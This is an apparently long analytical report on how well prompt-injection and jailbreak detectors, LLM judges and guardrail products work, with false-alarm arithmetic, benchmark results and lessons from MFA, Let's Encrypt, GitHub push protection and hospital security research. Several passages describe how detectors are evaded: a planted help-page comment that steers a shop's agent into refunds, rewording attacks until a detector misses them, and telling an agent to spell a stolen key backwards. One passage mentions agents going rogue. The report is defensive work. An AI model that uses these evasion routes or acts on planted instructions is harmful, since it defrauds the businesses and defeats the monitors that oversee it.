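A small classifier is a language model that developers train on examples of attacks and harmless text. It scores each text by how much it resembles the attacks. Meta's *Prompt-Guard-86M* (2024) describes a typical one, which reads 512 tokens at a time, so developers have to split longer documents. Like a pattern, a classifier can flag harmless text because it contains a trigger word. *InjecGuard* (2024) tested two well-known classifiers on a harmless sentence containing "ignore", and both called it malicious. The paper also introduced NotInject, a collection of harmless prompts with such trigger words. Some newer models still have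 this problem. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), a model called Granite wrongly flagged 1.8% of NotInject prompts with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three.

An LLM judge can assess whether an action makes sense. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, gave a judge the user's request and the output of one tool, then asked whether the output tried to make the assistant do something the user hadn't asked for. That is the right question to ask about the shop's refund. But judges are imperfect, and Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, puts the usual correlation between their scores and people's at roughly 0.70 to 0.85, based on earlier studies of many kinds of task.

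Two-pass designs, such as Datadog's classifier followed by a large model, combine detection methods to save time. Cisco lets customers choose patterns alone, patterns followed by a judge, or a judge first. Suppose a classifier flags 95% of attacks and 5% of harmless requests, and a judge then confirms 95% of the flagged attacks and clears 90% of the flagged harmless requests. Together they catch about 90% of attacks, and the judge cuts false alarms from 5% to 0.5% of harmless requests. The judge can't catch attacks that the classifier missed.

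### Why blocking is hard to sell

Helicone reports a 97% detection rate but no false-alarm rate. If the false-alarm rate were 1% and 1 million requests included 100 attacks, the check would catch 97 attacks and also flag 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless requests. Fewer than 1% of its 10,096 alarms would be real attacks.

In general, if a share *p* of requests are attacks, and a detector flags a share *d* of attacks and a share *f* of harmless requests, the share of alarms that are real is:

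*dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

The table keeps detection at 97% and varies the rest.

| Attacks per million requests | False-alarm rate | Attacks caught | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.9% | 97 | 38,996 | 0.25% |
| 100 | 1% | 97 | 9,999 | 0.96% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 97 | 1,000 | 8.8% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 97 | 100 | 49% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 9,700 | 9,900 | 49% |

The detection rate affects this result much less than the false-positive rate does. If the check caught only 70% of attacks, the share of alarms in the second row that are real would fall from 0.96% to 0.7%. A vendor that advertises only its detection rate omits the false-positive rate, which mostly determines whether customers can tolerate the product.

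The assumed 1% may be generous. Helicone doesn't say which version of Prompt Guard it uses. When Meta tested the first version on unfamiliar jailbreaks, the model caught 97.5% of them and wrongly flagged 3.9% of harmless prompts, the rate in the table's first row.

If the million requests arrive in one day and an employee needs a minute for each alarm, the 10,096 alarms take 168 hours to review. Ordinary security teams already have this problem. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites a security centre that received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01%, or roughly 2 to 13, were true attacks. Teams respond by adding exceptions to their detection rules. Each exception may be sensible, but together they narrow what the rules can detect.

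*StepShield* (2026) reports more encouraging results for an LLM judge, which caught 95.4% of the runs in which an agent went rogue and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the others. About 60% of its alarms were real, compared with 9% for a detector that used fixed patterns. But the share of real alarms depends on how common rogue runs are. In the test, 8.1% of runs were rogue, a rate *StepShield* treats as realistic. With 100 attacks per million requests, only 0.17% of the same judge's alarms would be real.

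Blocking can still save money if a missed attack costs much more than a wrong block. At the earlier figures of $240 per missed attack and $4 per wrong block, stopping 97 attacks saves $23,280, but 9,999 wrong blocks cost $39,996. The shop would break even at a false-alarm rate of about 0.58%.

The shop could also check fewer requests. It faces ten attacks a month among 30 million requests, so checking every request at a 1% false-alarm rate would produce 300,000 false alarms, at a cost of $1.2 million. If the agent pays 300 refunds a day and the shop checks only those, it makes 9,000 checks a month and gets about 90 false alarms. Those cost $360, and the check saves about $2,330. About one alarm in ten is now real, with the same detector, because the shop no longer checks millions of requests that couldn't cost it money.

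The reverse happens when a platform checks every step. Six independent checks, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, would interrupt 5.9% of harmless requests.

### What the threshold changes

A detector raises an alarm only if its score reaches a threshold. Datadog's *Get Started with AI Guard* gives a default of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. If a customer lowers it to 0.3, AI Guard flags more attacks but also more harmless requests, and raising it to 0.9 reduces both. Wavestone's *Benchmark of AI guardrails solutions* found the same trade-off in products from AWS, Microsoft and Google, with higher sensitivity blocking more harmless prompts. Coralogix, another observability vendor, uses a default of 0.7 for prompt injection, but its threshold can't be compared directly with Datadog's because two detectors can give the same text very different scores.

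In live traffic, a detector score of 0.5 can mean much less than an even chance of an attack, because developers often tune and test detectors on collections with many attacks. TrueFoundry, for example, built test sets of 400 samples that were about half harmful. If a detector's scores are accurate probabilities on such a set, a score of 0.5 is equally common among attacks and harmless requests. Among a million live requests with 100 attacks, a text with that score has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being an attack. It would need a score of 0.9999 to have an even chance.

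Raising a detector's threshold can make it miss most jailbreaks. hipocap's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 Model Card*, a copy of Meta's documentation, reports a test at a threshold that gave 1% false alarms. The first version of Prompt Guard caught 21.2% of jailbreaks in that test, compared with 97.5% at 3.9% false alarms on different test data. The larger version 2 model caught 97.5% at the stricter setting, so better training can improve the trade-off between missed jailbreaks and false alarms much more than adjusting the threshold can.

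Lowering the detection threshold doesn't always help. *From Detection to Decision* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026), a test by researchers at eBay, found that the larger Prompt Guard 2 model gave the attacks it missed an average score of 0.011. A threshold low enough to catch them would also flag a great many harmless texts.

### What a sample misses

Teams that use a judge on live traffic often score only a sample to save money. Suppose an application produces 20 harmful outputs in a day. A judge reads a random 5% of traffic and recognises 80% of the harmful outputs it reads, so it has a 4% chance of finding any given one. The chance of finding at least one is:

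1 − 0.96²⁰ ≈ 56%

On average the judge finds 0.8 of the 20, and users have already received all of them.

Sampling works better for problems that persist. After a week with 140 harmful outputs, the chance of finding at least one is over 99%, which is good enough to discover that a new prompt has made an agent rude. But in about two months out of three, sampling would miss all ten of the shop's monthly fraudulent refunds.

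At the 5.6% false-alarm rate in *StepShield*, the judge would also raise about 2,800 false alarms a day on 50,000 sampled requests. The shop would do better to judge all 300 daily refunds. It would find about eight of the ten fraudulent ones each month and get around 17 false alarms a day, which one person could review.

### What independent tests found

The broadest independent test is *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), which covered 33 systems, including specialised guardrails and general models such as GPT-5.4 acting as judges. None of the three researchers works for a guardrail vendor, and the UK AI Security Institute helped fund the work. Liu tested 15 prompt-injection detectors on the text an agent's tools return, and Lan and colleagues tested four on a mixed collection of 47,611 texts. The table gives some of the results.

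| Test | Detector | Harmful texts caught | Harmless texts flagged | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests (Waibl and colleagues) | Qwen3Guard | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.19 s |
| Jailbreaks (Waibl and colleagues) | Lakera Guard | 95.3% | 81.9% | 0.21 s |
| Prompt injection (Waibl and colleagues) | PIGuard | 92.1% | 0.3% | 0.21 s |
| Injection in tool outputs (Liu) | PIGuard | 2.1% | 1% | – |
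| Injection in tool outputs (Liu) | Prompt Guard 2, larger model | 69.4% | 1% | – |
| Injection in tool outputs (Liu) | Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 1% | – |
| Mixed attacks (Lan and colleagues) | Prompt Guard 2, larger model | 6.8% | 10.0% | 0.04 s |
| Mixed attacks (Lan and colleagues) | GPT-5.5 as judge | 82.9% | 13.0% | 3.9 s |

Content filters did best. Several systems caught over 92% of harmful requests with false-alarm rates below 1%, and the specialised ones were as accurate as the leading general models and faster. But the test set had only 300 harmless requests, so even a filter that wrongly flagged none of them could have a true false-alarm rate as high as about 1%, or 10,000 false alarms per million harmless requests. Waibl and colleagues also left out borderline cases, which real customers will send.

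Every dedicated jailbreak detector in *BELLS-O* had an average false-alarm rate above 25%. The harmless examples were hard because many were innocent requests worded like jailbreaks. Few of a shop's customers would send such messages, and the shop might be happy to block them, so Lakera Guard's 81.9% false-alarm rate probably overstates the trouble it would cause there. General models had a median false-alarm rate of 14.2% on this task, compared with 50.4% for the specialised detectors.

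The prompt-injection results are the most surprising. PIGuard caught 95.1% of attacks in BIPIA, a public collection of emails, tables and code with planted instructions, but only 2.1% in AgentDojo, which simulates an agent with tools for banking, travel and office work. Liu traced much of the difference to training data. PIGuard's developers had trained it on 1,116 examples from BIPIA, though not on the BIPIA attacks in Liu's test. A November 2025 comparison by Mozilla.ai had used BIPIA to conclude that PIGuard detects indirect attacks effectively.

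Liu also found that PIGuard detected familiar attacks no better than new ones when they appeared inside a tool's output (52.1% against 55.8%). Its training data had included the familiar ones only as short prompts. Horizon-Labs, which was trained on text like what agents read, did best on both of Liu's agent tests. Developers should therefore look for a detector whose training examples resemble their application's data.

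Liu measured false alarms by replaying the correct tool calls for each task with no attack present. The detectors flagged from none to over 90% of these harmless outputs. PIGuard gave the message "Password updated." the highest possible score. It flagged 29.5% of AgentDojo's outputs, which would have stopped 59.8% of tasks because most tasks use several tools. A detector from Protect AI flagged about 1% of ordinary emails but 30.1% of the same tool outputs, so a developer who tested it only on ordinary prose would have missed the problem.

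Lan and colleagues' results look worse partly because 86% of their attacks came from BIPIA, where Prompt Guard 2 also does badly in Liu's test. They also tried a two-pass design. To miss no more than 1% of attacks, they had to send about 92% of texts to the judge, so the design saved little time. The system still flagged over 40% of harmless texts. They had set the judge to miss as few attacks as possible, so a more balanced setting would raise fewer false alarms.

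All of these tests used fixed sets of attacks, so detection rates would be lower against an attacker who adapts to a particular detector, as Liu points out.

### How vendors' claims compare

Meta reports that Prompt Guard 2 detects 97.5% of attacks in a private collection of jailbreaks, at a 1% false-alarm rate. At the same false-alarm rate, Liu reports 69.4% on AgentDojo, 57.9% on a simulated customer-service agent and 10.4% on BIPIA. Meta designed version 2 to detect explicit attempts to override a model's instructions, a narrower target than BIPIA's attacks. Both sets of figures can therefore be accurate, but a developer who saw only Meta's would expect too much of the model.

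NeuralTrust, a security vendor, claims that its commercial model detects 99.8% of indirect prompt injections with a false-alarm rate of 0.6%. The card for its free model, *Prompt Guard OSS Small* (2026), reports 99% accuracy on the company's own test data, but false-alarm rates of 33.9% on NotInject and 83.4% on another outside dataset. The commercial model may be much better, but the free model's results show that a vendor's own test can reveal little about how a model will perform on other people's traffic.

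Other comparisons also show that products can detect attacks well and still make enough errors to disrupt legitimate use if set to block. The top product in *A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails* (2026) caught 96.5% of attacks but flagged about 10% of harmless inputs. *Inside AI Guardrails* (Sendín, 2026) tested products on 80,000 Dutch-language prompts, and the best, Cisco AI Defense, had an F1 score of 0.845. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are real, so a product with 84.5% on both would get this score. The share of alarms that are real would be far lower in live traffic, where attacks are rarer.

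Datadog's guide to AI Guard gives a typical delay but no detection or false-alarm rate. *Evaluating our AI Guard application to improve quality and control cost*, by Mola, Guo and Potts, describes how Datadog tests it on simulated attacks and real traffic from its own agents. In one case, AI Guard flagged a request for help with maths because the answer contained Python code. Engineers found the cause in the trace and fixed it without reducing detection. Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, found that other companies' guardrails also commonly misjudged requests to review code.

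Detection rates also don't measure how much harm a guardrail prevents, because an attack the detector misses may still fail against the model. *Cybersecurity for Agents* reports Meta's own test of LlamaFirewall, a free package that includes Prompt Guard 2. Attacks on ten agents succeeded 17.6% of the time without it and 1.7% with it. Even if an independent test found half that reduction, the package would be worth having for an agent that can spend money.

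### How long the checks take

Small classifiers add little delay. Lan and colleagues measured about 44 milliseconds for Prompt Guard 2 and 3.9 seconds for the GPT-5.5 judge, including the time to reach it over the internet. At those speeds, the shop's six checks take about a quarter of a second with the classifier and about 23 seconds with the judge.

In two-pass designs, some checks take much longer than the typical one. *Gate AI* (2026), in which developers evaluate their own detector, reports a median delay of 53 milliseconds, but 5% of checks take longer than 571 milliseconds. If delays are independent, about a quarter of requests with six checks would include at least one check that slow. Developers of voice agents should therefore ask vendors for the 95th-percentile delay as well as the median.

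### Which features could be on by default

Redaction of card numbers and other data with a fixed format is reliable enough to be on by default before a platform stores a trace. The customer already has the reply by then, so if the redaction masks a parcel number by mistake, the only effect is that an engineer can't read it in the trace. Redacting text before it reaches the model needs more care, because a shop's agent can't look up a parcel without its number.

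Filters for clearly harmful content work well enough to block by default in most public applications, as long as developers can loosen them. Azure's filters already block by default. Jailbreak detectors flag too many harmless requests, so they should start in monitor-only mode.

Prompt-injection detectors shouldn't block every suspicious text by default either. Holding only suspicious irreversible actions for review is more practical, since at a 1% false-alarm rate the shop would have about three false alarms a day to check.

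An observability platform could also test a detector on each customer's own records before turning on blocking. Liu found that detectors with high false-alarm rates on one agent benchmark tended to have high rates on the other, but detection rates on one were a poor guide to detection rates on the other. False alarms are also easy to measure, since nearly all recorded traffic is harmless. If a detector flags none of 3,000 harmless tool outputs, its false-alarm rate on such outputs is probably below 0.1%. The shop produces that many outputs in minutes, and its platform already stores them if the shop records message text. A team that doesn't record message text could run the detector in monitor-only mode for a few days.

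## Security features built into tools people already used

Supporters of bundling expect people to use protection that comes with a tool they already have. Older security features such as mandatory two-step login, free website encryption and blocks on leaked keys in code were large-scale tests of this idea. They have a good record, but the most successful ones were free, on by default, rarely wrong, and shown when someone could easily act on them. Few LLM guardrails meet all four conditions.

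### A second login step

Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires proof of identity besides a password, such as approval in a phone app. When Microsoft first offered MFA to every organisation using Office 365 or Microsoft 365, less than 2% of monthly users had it, according to Miller (2025), an analyst who covers the company.

In October 2019, Microsoft began turning on a package called security defaults for every new organisation, regardless of licence. The package makes everyone register for multi-factor authentication. Administrators need it at every login, while other users need it only when factors such as their location or device call for it. Weinert (2022), in *Raising the Baseline Security for all Organizations in the World*, reported that the package protected more than 30 million organisations, and that most left it on. Those organisations had 80% less compromise than Microsoft's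 customers overall.

Weinert ran identity security at Microsoft, and the 80% figure doesn't come from a controlled comparison. New organisations have fewer forgotten accounts and less old software, so they might have been safer anyway. Weinert also wrote that more than 99.9% of hacked accounts lacked MFA, but how much this shows depends on how many accounts had it. If only 2% did, about 98% of hacked accounts would lack MFA even if it did nothing. With Weinert's figure, accounts with MFA would be 2% of all accounts but less than 0.1% of hacked ones. If the accounts were otherwise alike, MFA would have cut the risk by about 95%.

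Microsoft extended the package to older organisations in 2022, starting with those that had no access rules of their own and didn't use outdated login methods, which the package would have broken. It prompted administrators to accept, refuse or wait up to 14 days. That prompt is a precedent for asking AI Guard's customers to choose between monitoring and blocking.

The comparison with guardrails is weaker when the check is wrong, because a real employee can approve an unnecessary MFA request in seconds, but a customer whose message a guardrail wrongly blocks has no quick way to prove good intentions. The shop could have someone confirm each refund before the agent pays it. A member of staff would be a better choice than the customer, who might well say yes to an unexpected $240.

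### Free certificates for small websites

HTTPS encrypts the connection between a browser and a website, so nobody in between can read or change the page. To use it, a site needs a certificate that links its name to an encryption key. In 2015, the five largest sellers charged an average of $178 a year for a basic certificate, according to *Let's Encrypt* by Aas, Barnes and colleagues. Installing one often took an administrator over an hour, and about 20% of certificates expired before anyone renewed them.

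Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit service that opened in December 2015, issues free certificates that software can install and renew. Its certificates last only 90 days, partly to discourage people from renewing them by hand. Among the million most popular sites, 2.2% of those using Let's Encrypt had an expired certificate in 2019, compared with 3.9% of all sites using HTTPS.

Encrypted traffic grew quickly over the same period. ISRG (2025), the organisation that runs Let's Encrypt, reports that the worldwide share of encrypted connections rose from below 30% to around 80% in about five years and has stayed there since. *A Note from our Executive Director* (Aas, 2025) gives a starting figure of 39%, so the size of the increase depends on the measure.

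Let's Encrypt directly accounts for only a small part of it. In 2019, about 35% of the top million sites with HTTPS used its certificates, but those certificates protected only 3.6% of new secure connections in a test version of Firefox. Most traffic goes to big sites, which usually bought certificates elsewhere. Browsers had also started requiring HTTPS for some features, and Aas acknowledges that Let's Encrypt doesn't deserve all the credit.

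The evidence is much better for small sites, which also most resemble small teams building agents. About 200 hosting companies built Let's Encrypt into their services, and some of them encrypted every customer's site automatically, so site owners didn't have to know what a certificate was. An earlier company, StartCom, had offered free certificates for non-commercial use since 2011, but it charged to cancel them. Aas and colleagues attribute Let's Encrypt's success to being both free and fully automated, a combination no earlier provider had tried.

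Certificates are also cheap to give away. ISRG spent about $3 million in 2018. Even if it had spent that much in each of its first three years, the 538 million certificates it issued would have cost less than 2 cents each. But a guardrail has to run on every message. At a hundredth of a cent per check, the shop's 6 million daily checks would cost a vendor $54,000 over the 90 days that one certificate lasts. Checking only the shop's 300 daily refunds would cost $2.70 over the same period, so a vendor could easily include those checks for free.

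### Keys that GitHub blocks

GitHub, Microsoft's site for storing and sharing code, has a feature called push protection that is closer to a guardrail. Developers sometimes leave a password or access key in their code by mistake, and anyone who finds it can use it. Push protection scans code as a developer uploads it and blocks the upload if it contains a known type of key. The developer can remove the key, or override the block by marking the key as a false alarm, a test key or something to fix later.

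GitHub introduced the feature in stages, changing the price and the default at different times.

| Start | Where it applied | Price | Default | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | Customers of GitHub's security package | Paid | Off | 17,000 potential leaks prevented by May 2023 |
| May 2023 | Public repositories (collections of code) | Free | Off | – |
| February 2024 | All uploads to public repositories | Free | On | "Millions" of secrets blocked by April 2025 |
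| April 2025 | Private repositories, as a separate product | $19 a month per active contributor | Off | – |

The early figure comes from GitHub's *Push protection is generally available, and free for all public repositories* (2023), which estimates that each prevented leak saved five to six hours of repair work. GitHub's *Keeping secrets out of public repositories* (2024) announced the change of default, and GitHub (2025) set the price for private code.

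Each of the two results covers about a year, and the second is at least 100 times the first. The default doesn't explain the whole difference, because far more people upload public code than had bought the security package, and GitHub had expanded the list of keys it recognised from 69 types to more than 200. A count for the nine months when the feature was free but optional would help separate the effect of the price from that of the default.

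GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2025* (2025) provides better evidence, because it compares different kinds of secret on the same site over the same months. After GitHub changed the default, leaks fell sharply for OpenAI keys and GitHub app keys, which are easy to recognise because they start with a fixed series of characters. Leaks of MySQL and MongoDB passwords, which have no such prefix, did not fall noticeably. If developers had simply become more careful, leaks of both kinds should have fallen. GitGuardian sells a competing scanner, so it had no commercial reason to exaggerate the success of GitHub's.

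A recognisable prefix did not always reduce leaks, since leaks of Google's keys rose even though they have one. New services can also go unprotected at first. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) found 113,000 leaked keys for the Chinese AI company DeepSeek in 2025 and attributes them to the delay before protection covers a new provider.

GitGuardian found 28.65 million new leaked secrets in public code in 2025, 34% more than the year before. But public code changes grew by 43%, so leaks per change fell by about 6%. Blocking new leaks does nothing about old ones. More than 64% of the leaked secrets that worked in 2022 still worked in January 2026 because nobody had cancelled them.

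### Why a key is easier to block than a prompt

GitHub made its own keys easy to detect. The old keys were 40 characters long and looked like many other strings in a program. GitHub gave the new ones a prefix, such as "ghp_", and expected this alone to cut false alarms to 0.5%. It also made the last six characters a checksum, which software calculates from the rest of the key. A random string has at most about a 1 in 4 billion chance of ending in the correct checksum.

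A scanner that examined a billion random strings with the right prefix would probably flag none of them by mistake, while a prompt-injection detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag 10 million of a billion harmless messages. Whether a vendor can turn on blocking for everyone depends largely on the false-alarm rate.

A key is also either valid or not, and the company that issued it can check. *Pushed by Accident* (2022) explains that GitHub gets the formats it scans for from the companies that issue the keys, though some secrets, such as the SSH keys people use to log in to servers, have no central issuer that could cancel them. Malicious sentences have no issuer either, so no company can supply their format or check a match. "Refund the latest order in full" is a reasonable request from a customer but an attack when it appears on a help page, so the wording alone isn't enough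 to identify an attack.

Leaked keys are easier to detect than planted comments. An attacker can reword a comment until a detector misses it, but a key stops working if any character changes, and the developer who leaks it isn't trying to get it past the scanner. This advantage is smaller with agents, because an attacker could tell an agent to spell a stolen key backwards. A check on the tool's response would still detect the key in its original form before the model reads it, as one did in Matsuzaki's demonstration.

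GitHub blocked exact matches by default but, in effect, ran a less certain detector in monitor-only mode. When it launched push protection for paying customers, it limited blocking to keys "that can be detected accurately". In 2024 it added an AI detector for ordinary passwords, which have no fixed format. This detector raises alerts but doesn't block uploads (GitHub, *Secret scanning detects generic passwords with AI (public beta)*, 2024). The alerts went into a separate tab, which GitHub later labelled "Experimental" (GitHub, *Copilot secret scanning for generic passwords is generally available*, 2024).

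GitHub has since expanded push protection, and its documentation now lists private keys and generic API keys among the things it can block. Detectors are also improving. *IssueGuard* (Rahman, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) presents one, with an F1 score of 92.7%, that warns people before they post a secret in a bug report. That is accurate enough for a warning the writer can dismiss, but not for a block with no override.

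Some rules for agents are as exact as a checksum. The payment system can enforce a $20 refund limit without interpreting any text, and can check that an order belongs to the logged-in customer. Observability vendors could also block known types of keys in tool responses by default. These rules wouldn't have detected the planted comment, but the refund limit would have made it almost worthless to the attacker.

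### Updates that arrive ready to merge

Most software depends on packages that other people wrote, and old versions often have known security flaws. Dependabot, a free tool built into GitHub, proposes updates as pull requests, which are changes that a developer can review and merge into the code with a click. GitHub alerts project owners to vulnerable packages without any setup, but they have to turn on the automatic pull requests.

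*Automating Dependency Updates in Practice* (He, He and colleagues, 2022) studied 1,823 active projects and found that developers merged about 70% of ordinary updates and 75% of security updates. For ordinary updates, half of the merges happened within about four hours. An earlier study of a similar tool, Greenkeeper, found that developers merged only 32% of its updates because they worried that an update would break their code and were tired of the notifications.

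The 70% covers only projects that had merged at least ten Dependabot updates. It leaves out projects that ignored the tool, which a test of bundling would need to count. Dependabot's effect on how outdated the packages were is also uncertain. In the 613 projects the researchers examined for this, the average delay behind the latest versions fell from 74 to 49 days in the three months before adoption, and from 49 to 25 days in the three months after. Some teams had therefore probably started a clean-up and adopted Dependabot as part of it.

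The survey responses help explain why developers merge so many updates. About 85% of respondents said they quickly merge an update if their automated tests pass, and otherwise update by hand. The tests let them check quickly whether the change is safe. Dependabot also has a compatibility score, based on how often an update passed other projects' tests, but it was available for only 3.4% of updates. Developers merged 30% of the updates that scored below 80%.

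Developers still get tired of Dependabot. About 31% agreed that it opened more pull requests than they could handle, and 11.3% of the projects had replaced it.

An observability platform could copy the useful part of this by attaching a proposed fix to each alert. The shop's alert could include a change that adds a limit to the refund tool, along with a test on last month's refunds showing how many legitimate ones the limit would have delayed. The engineer would then only have to decide whether to accept the change, rather than start an investigation. To run the test, the platform would need recorded tool arguments, which some teams leave out of their traces.

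### The same warnings at night and during review

Facebook's experience with Infer, a program that looks for bugs in code without running it, shows how much timing can matter. At first, Infer scanned the company's whole Android app every night. Its developers picked 20 to 30 of the bugs it found and assigned each one to the engineer most likely to be able to fix it. They believed fewer than 20% of the reports were false alarms, but the engineers fixed almost none of the bugs.

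The team then had Infer comment on code during review, when another engineer was already reading the change, and the fix rate rose to over 70%. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano et al., 2019) reports that the analysis and its false-alarm rate had not changed. Engineers gave two explanations. A nightly report forced them to stop their work and recall other code, and it often concerned code they had never worked on, whereas a review comment was about code they had just written.

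The overnight trial was small, but chance is very unlikely to explain a difference this large. However, the type of problem reported changed along with the timing. The nightly scan covered old code, while the review comments usually covered only problems that the new change had introduced. Developers can more easily ignore an old bug in an app that seems to work than a mistake in code they haven't released yet.

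Reporting findings outside code review can work when the readers are different. Zoncolan, Facebook's tool for finding security flaws, also gives security engineers a searchable, sortable list of all its findings, and they pass the important ones on to product teams. Engineers acted on more than 80% of Zoncolan's reports, and the tool found 43% of the company's severe security bugs. Facebook accepts more false alarms for security problems because it has specialists to review them.

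A guardrail in monitor-only mode is closer to the nightly list. It reports on requests that finished hours ago, in a dashboard that an engineer has to remember to open. A large company can give that dashboard to a security team, as Facebook did with Zoncolan. A three-person startup would do better with warnings during development. For example, when a developer at the shop first connects the refund tool, the platform could warn that the tool can pay out money without a limit. That warning would appear once, to the person who can fix the problem, and wouldn't depend on detecting an attack.

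### Logs that cost extra

Microsoft left a useful security feature, detailed email logs, out of its cheaper plans. The logs recorded when somebody accessed individual messages. In 2023, hackers whom Microsoft linked to China broke into accounts on Exchange Online, its hosted email service. The US State Department noticed because it paid for a plan with the logs and had staff watching them. Organisations on cheaper plans couldn't have found the break-in the same way. After criticism from officials and security experts, Microsoft agreed to give many more customers the logs at no extra charge.

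The State Department's logs also helped other victims, because the department's report led Microsoft to investigate and warn them. Customers deciding whether to pay for better logs have little reason to consider the benefit to others, so too few will buy them. This is a good argument for including security logs in every plan.

This case is the closest to what observability platforms sell, because the product records activity but doesn't block it. Many platforms also charge more for audit logs and longer storage. Free logs alone would not be enough for most small teams, because they don't have people who know what to look for, as the State Department did.

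### Which conditions mattered

The successful features often met several conditions at once, so their success alone doesn't show which one mattered most. The table compares these features with Datadog's AI Guard.

| Feature | On by default | No extra charge | Few false alarms | Appears when someone can act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's security defaults | Yes | Yes | Real users can pass the check | Yes, at login |
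| Let's Encrypt through a hosting company | Often | Often | Nothing to judge | No action needed |
| Push protection for known keys | Yes, for public code | Yes, for public code | Yes | Yes, before the upload |
| Dependabot's updates | No | Yes | Depends on the project's tests | Yes, as a ready-made change |
| Infer's nightly list | Not applicable | Yes, as an internal tool | Under 20%, by its developers' estimate | No |
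| Infer during code review | Yes | Yes, as an internal tool | Same as the nightly list | Yes |
| Microsoft's detailed email logs before 2023 | No | No | Not applicable | Only if staff watch them |
| Datadog's AI Guard | No | No, a separate product | No published rate | Yes, if blocking is on |

Some of the cases help separate the effects of timing, accuracy, defaults and price. Infer is the best evidence for timing, because the analysis stayed the same and the main change was when engineers saw the results. Push protection is good evidence for accuracy, because it applied one default to every kind of secret and the only kinds that became rarer were some of the easily recognised ones. Under 2% of users had MFA when it was optional, but most new organisations left it on when it became the default. The effect of price is the hardest to isolate, because Let's Encrypt made certificates free and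 automatic at the same time.

These are also some of the best-known successes in software security. Features that vendors turned on and quietly withdrew are less likely to be documented, so these cases probably make bundling look better than it is.

Keeping false alarms low is the hardest condition for guardrails to meet. GitHub cites a study in which 75% of its secret scanner's findings were real, compared with 46% for the next best tool, and GitHub's *Making secret scanning more trustworthy* still describes false alarms as a reason developers lose confidence in alerts. If a typical prompt-injection detector checked every message, fewer than 1% of its alarms might be real. A vendor can quickly cut the price of such a detector or turn it on by default, but customers would mostly learn to turn it off. Narrower checks, such as holding suspicious refunds or blocking known keys, have a much better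 chance of repeating GitHub's success.

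## Security bought to satisfy auditors

Companies also buy security because a law requires it or a customer asks for proof. Critics of bundling worry that these buyers may lose interest once the auditor is satisfied. Research on American hospitals and recent disputes over SOC 2, a common type of security report, give the critics some support. Security bought under outside pressure seems to protect less per purchase, but a mandate can still reduce breaches overall. The hospital study that best fits the critics' view is also weaker than it first appears.

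### Hospitals that bought before a breach

American hospitals have to disclose data breaches, and detailed records exist of the security products they own. Kwon and Johnson (2014), in *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector*, used both to compare hospitals that invested in security before a breach with those that invested after one. The sample was 2,386 hospitals over five years, according to Johnson (2013), in *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?*

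They used a Cox model, which estimates how a factor changes the rate at which something happens over time:

*h*(*t*) = *h*₀(*t*) × e^(*βx*)

Here *h*₀(*t*) is the breach rate of a comparison group at time *t*. If *x* is 1 for hospitals that invested early and 0 for the others, e^*β* is the early investors' breach rate divided by the others' rate. A ratio of 0.7, for example, would mean that early investors had a 30% lower rate. Kwon and Johnson found that early investment was associated with fewer security failures and was more cost-effective.

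Kwon and Johnson's most important finding for guardrails is that outside pressure weakened the effect of early investment. They concluded that voluntary purchases do more good than involuntary ones, as critics of bundling would expect.

A mandate can still reduce total breaches even if it weakens the average effect of a purchase. Suppose 20 of 100 similar hospitals would buy a security product voluntarily and cut their breaches by 30%. A law then makes the other 80 buy it too, and because they use it carelessly, they cut theirs by only 10%. The average effect of a purchase falls from 30% to 14%. But total breaches across the 100 hospitals are 14% lower than with no purchases, compared with 6% lower when only the volunteers bought.

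The comparison between early and late investors is also limited because hospitals decided for themselves whether to invest early, and those that did may have had better managers. The late investors had already suffered a breach, so they may have been easier or more attractive targets from the start.

### How to recognise symbolic adoption

An organisation's adoption of a security practice is symbolic if the aim is mainly to look responsible, and substantive if the practice becomes part of everyday work. In *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) tried to distinguish the two among American hospitals, using 938 breaches between 2005 and 2013. Their data covered 3,998 hospitals in the first year and 5,882 in the last.

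They had no direct measure of how seriously a hospital took its security, so they inferred it in steps. They first counted which security technologies each hospital had, from firewalls to fingerprint scanners, and averaged the count over the years. Next, they assumed that hospitals belonged to two hidden groups whose risk of a breach changed differently over time. For each group, the model has the form:

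log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = (*a* + *cN*) + (*b* + *dN*)*t*

In this formula, *p* is the chance of a breach in a given year, *N* is the average number of security technologies, and *t* is the number of years since 2005. Each group has its own values of *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. A hospital's breach record determines how likely it is to belong to each group.

Finally, Angst and colleagues checked which characteristics predicted the group a hospital belonged to. The group whose risk rose faster tended to contain older, smaller, for-profit and religious hospitals, and members of small hospital chains. It also had fewer early adopters of rare technologies. Theories of how organisations seek approval had led them to expect these characteristics in symbolic adopters, so they gave the group that label. They had also expected teaching hospitals to be symbolic adopters, but found the opposite.

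By 2013, the estimated yearly chance of a breach was 37.8 percentage points higher for symbolic adopters than for substantive ones with the same average number of technologies. Angst and colleagues conclude that security technology needs to be closely integrated with a hospital's work to be effective.

The gap is less informative than it looks because the model used breaches to sort the hospitals. Anything that increased a hospital's breaches, such as old computers or a small budget, would push it toward the "symbolic" group. Only 121 hospitals, or 2.1%, had a recorded breach in 2013, so if the model's predictions roughly match that total, symbolic adopters can be no more than about 5% of hospitals. That is far too few to support critics who think most compliance purchases are for show.

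The published coefficients also allow a more direct check because they show how the odds of a breach change with one more security technology.

| Group | 2005 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic | 11% lower (could easily be chance) | 43% higher |
| Substantive | 46% higher | 72% higher |

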